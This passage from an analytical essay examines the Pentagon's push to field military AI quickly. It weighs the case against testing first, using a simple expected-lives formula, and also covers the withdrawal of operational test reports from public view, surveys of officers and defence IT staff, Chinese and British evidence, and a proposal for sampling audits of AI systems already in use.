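Supporters of faster acquisition argue that waiting is also dangerous. Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that troops spend less time without equipment they need. In January he argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Major programmes are indeed slow, now taking more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to MeriTalk's summary of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

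The other argument for speed is that use produces evidence that no test can. The strategy's supporters want to "weaponize learning speed", a phrase quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Ukrainian drone crews, for example, learn within days about new Russian jamming that a test range could not have predicted. The GAO partly agrees. In its 2025 review of weapons testing, it recommended repeated tests and continuing input from users. The department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one (GAO).

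Whether it is better to test first depends largely on how quickly people would notice a fault in use. Suppose that a new tool has a probability p of containing a serious fault, and that a test lasting t months would find it. A sound tool saves B lives a month. A faulty one costs H lives a month until someone notices the fault, which takes m months. Testing first then saves more lives than it costs if

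pHm > (1 − p)Bt

Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of being faulty and testing it would take two months. A sound tool saves two lives a month, and a faulty one loses ten. Waiting for the test would lose 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.6 lives on average. If a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for six months, the test would save 0.1 × 10 × 6 = 6 lives on average, so the command should test first. If people would notice the fault within a month, the test would save at most one life on average, and the command should field the tool at once.

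The calculation favours fielding a guided drone quickly, because its crew often sees it miss, but it favours more testing for a targeting platform, because nobody may learn for months that the file on a struck building was wrong. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a problem for supporters of fast fielding. Without monitoring, m could be very long, and the evidence that use is supposed to produce would not reach anyone.

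The War on the Rocks commentary criticizes the strategy but calls the removal of old barriers necessary and long overdue. It objects that the Pentagon did not build the capacity to evaluate what it was adopting. In May the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation. The department then missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading AI projects. In September, three Democratic senators wrote that agencies seemed to be putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

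Some evidence also suggests that testing is not the main cause of delay. The GAO examined eight programmes on the rapid pathway in detail and found that seven still relied on immature technology. Other rapid programmes ended without producing anything usable. Waiving tests would not have made the technology in these programmes ready. This applies less to commercial language models, which arrive as working products, so approvals probably account for more of the time it takes to field them.

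### The test reports disappear from public view

The public now has less evidence for judging this argument. By August 2026 the operational test office had removed all its public reports from its website, including annual reports that had been there for years, and readers need an access card issued by the department to see them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August and argued that publication helps to get dangerous defects fixed, according to Military Times. The law requires the office to publish the annual reports it sends to Congress.

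A defence official gave a security reason, saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, because one report might mention that a radar works poorly in heavy rain and another that a ship carries that radar, and software can now make thousands of such connections with little effort.

Critics reply that the removal is part of a wider effort to escape scrutiny. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, called it suspicious that the Pentagon had weakened the office before proposing a huge increase in its own budget. He also said Congress would have much less information when deciding how to buy weapons.

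The security argument is weak for the old reports, because any foreign intelligence service could have copied them years ago and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has put an archive of them online. The argument is stronger for future reports, which would describe weaknesses that an enemy does not yet know about. But the office could withhold the conditions in which a weapon fails and still publish whether it passed, how many trials it had and whether the testers thought the trials were realistic. If an AI system passed every trial, outsiders could then calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.

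### What officers and engineers report

Surveys can reach people auditors do not interview. In *Trust but Verify* (2024), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, described an experiment with officers at the Army and Naval war colleges. He gave them descriptions of imaginary AI systems and varied the features at random to see which ones changed their trust. They trusted a system more if it had a non-lethal purpose, worked precisely and left a human in charge. They also trusted it more if it protected American troops and civilians, and if it was subject to international regulation.

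These preferences are sensible, and they suggest that senior officers do not trust a system just because it is new. But the officers had to take the descriptions as true. In a headquarters, nobody can guarantee that a classifier is precise, and a supplier may claim that it is without evidence. Kahn's West Point cadets followed advice much more readily when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, whether or not the advice was right. Together, the two results suggest that officers care about the right qualities but may accept a claim that a system has them.

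MeriTalk's *The Pentagon's Push From Lab to Operational AI* reports a survey of defence IT leaders, the people who install the software. Of the respondents, 37% reported difficulty validating models in classified environments, and 97% credited generative AI with measurable productivity gains. Only 41% were deploying tools for continuous monitoring, so it is not clear how nearly all of them measured those gains. A trade publication's survey probably also attracts people who favour the technology, which makes their reports of problems more convincing than their reports of benefits.

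Chinese specialists describe similar difficulties. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles. Many writers doubted that China yet had the technology to carry out its plans for military AI. They described problems with collecting and managing military data, with sensors and networks, and with testing and evaluation. Some also worried that commanders could not trust the systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its developers have much less combat data of their own than American or Ukrainian developers do.

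The articles show that at least some Chinese experts regard poor testing as an obstacle to using AI in war. This matters for the American debate because people who want AI fielded quickly often treat China as a competitor that will not wait for tests. The articles do not show how the People's Liberation Army tests its systems. Researchers may emphasise problems they hope to be funded to solve, and they cannot publish secret test results. The articles are also several years old.

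British evidence comes mainly from parliamentary inquiries. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee reported evidence that the Ministry of Defence's procurement lacked accountability and was weak in software and data, and suggested that procurement might need revolutionary change. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 2025 that the ministry's rhetoric on AI did not match the reality. Both committees relied mostly on witnesses and written submissions. Britain does not seem to have GAO-style studies of how project teams apply JSP 936, so it is unclear whether its testing is better or worse than America's.

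### Looking past the paperwork

Audits and surveys can overstate how well a system is tested. An official who answers "yes" to a question about monitoring may mean a program that only records whether the software is running. An auditor who asks for a test plan may receive a good plan for a test that nobody ran, or for one that reused the training images. People also have reasons to give favourable answers about their own projects. Audits and surveys can also understate testing, because a small team may test its classifier thoroughly but keep poor records.

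Auditors with the right clearances can examine classified programmes, but they may not be able to publish what they find. The Pentagon also loses some knowledge it could share internally. Officials told the GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in contracts, because department policy did not require it.

A more revealing audit would start with AI systems in use. Auditors could choose 30 at random and ask for the test report on the exact version troops were using that day. They would check whether the test conditions matched those in the field, and whether anyone had responded to the last alert from the monitoring software. If all 30 passed, auditors could use the formula for a run with no failures to estimate that less than about 10% of systems in use would fail.

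The auditors should also repeat part of the test for a few of the 30 systems. They could run the model on new pictures that neither the developers nor the original testers had seen, and give ten of its regular users a set of cases with planted errors. If the results differed greatly from the original report, they would reveal a problem that no questionnaire or file would show. This would cost much more than counting posts, and the auditors would need technical staff and access to classified networks. They could publish the number of systems that failed without naming any of them.
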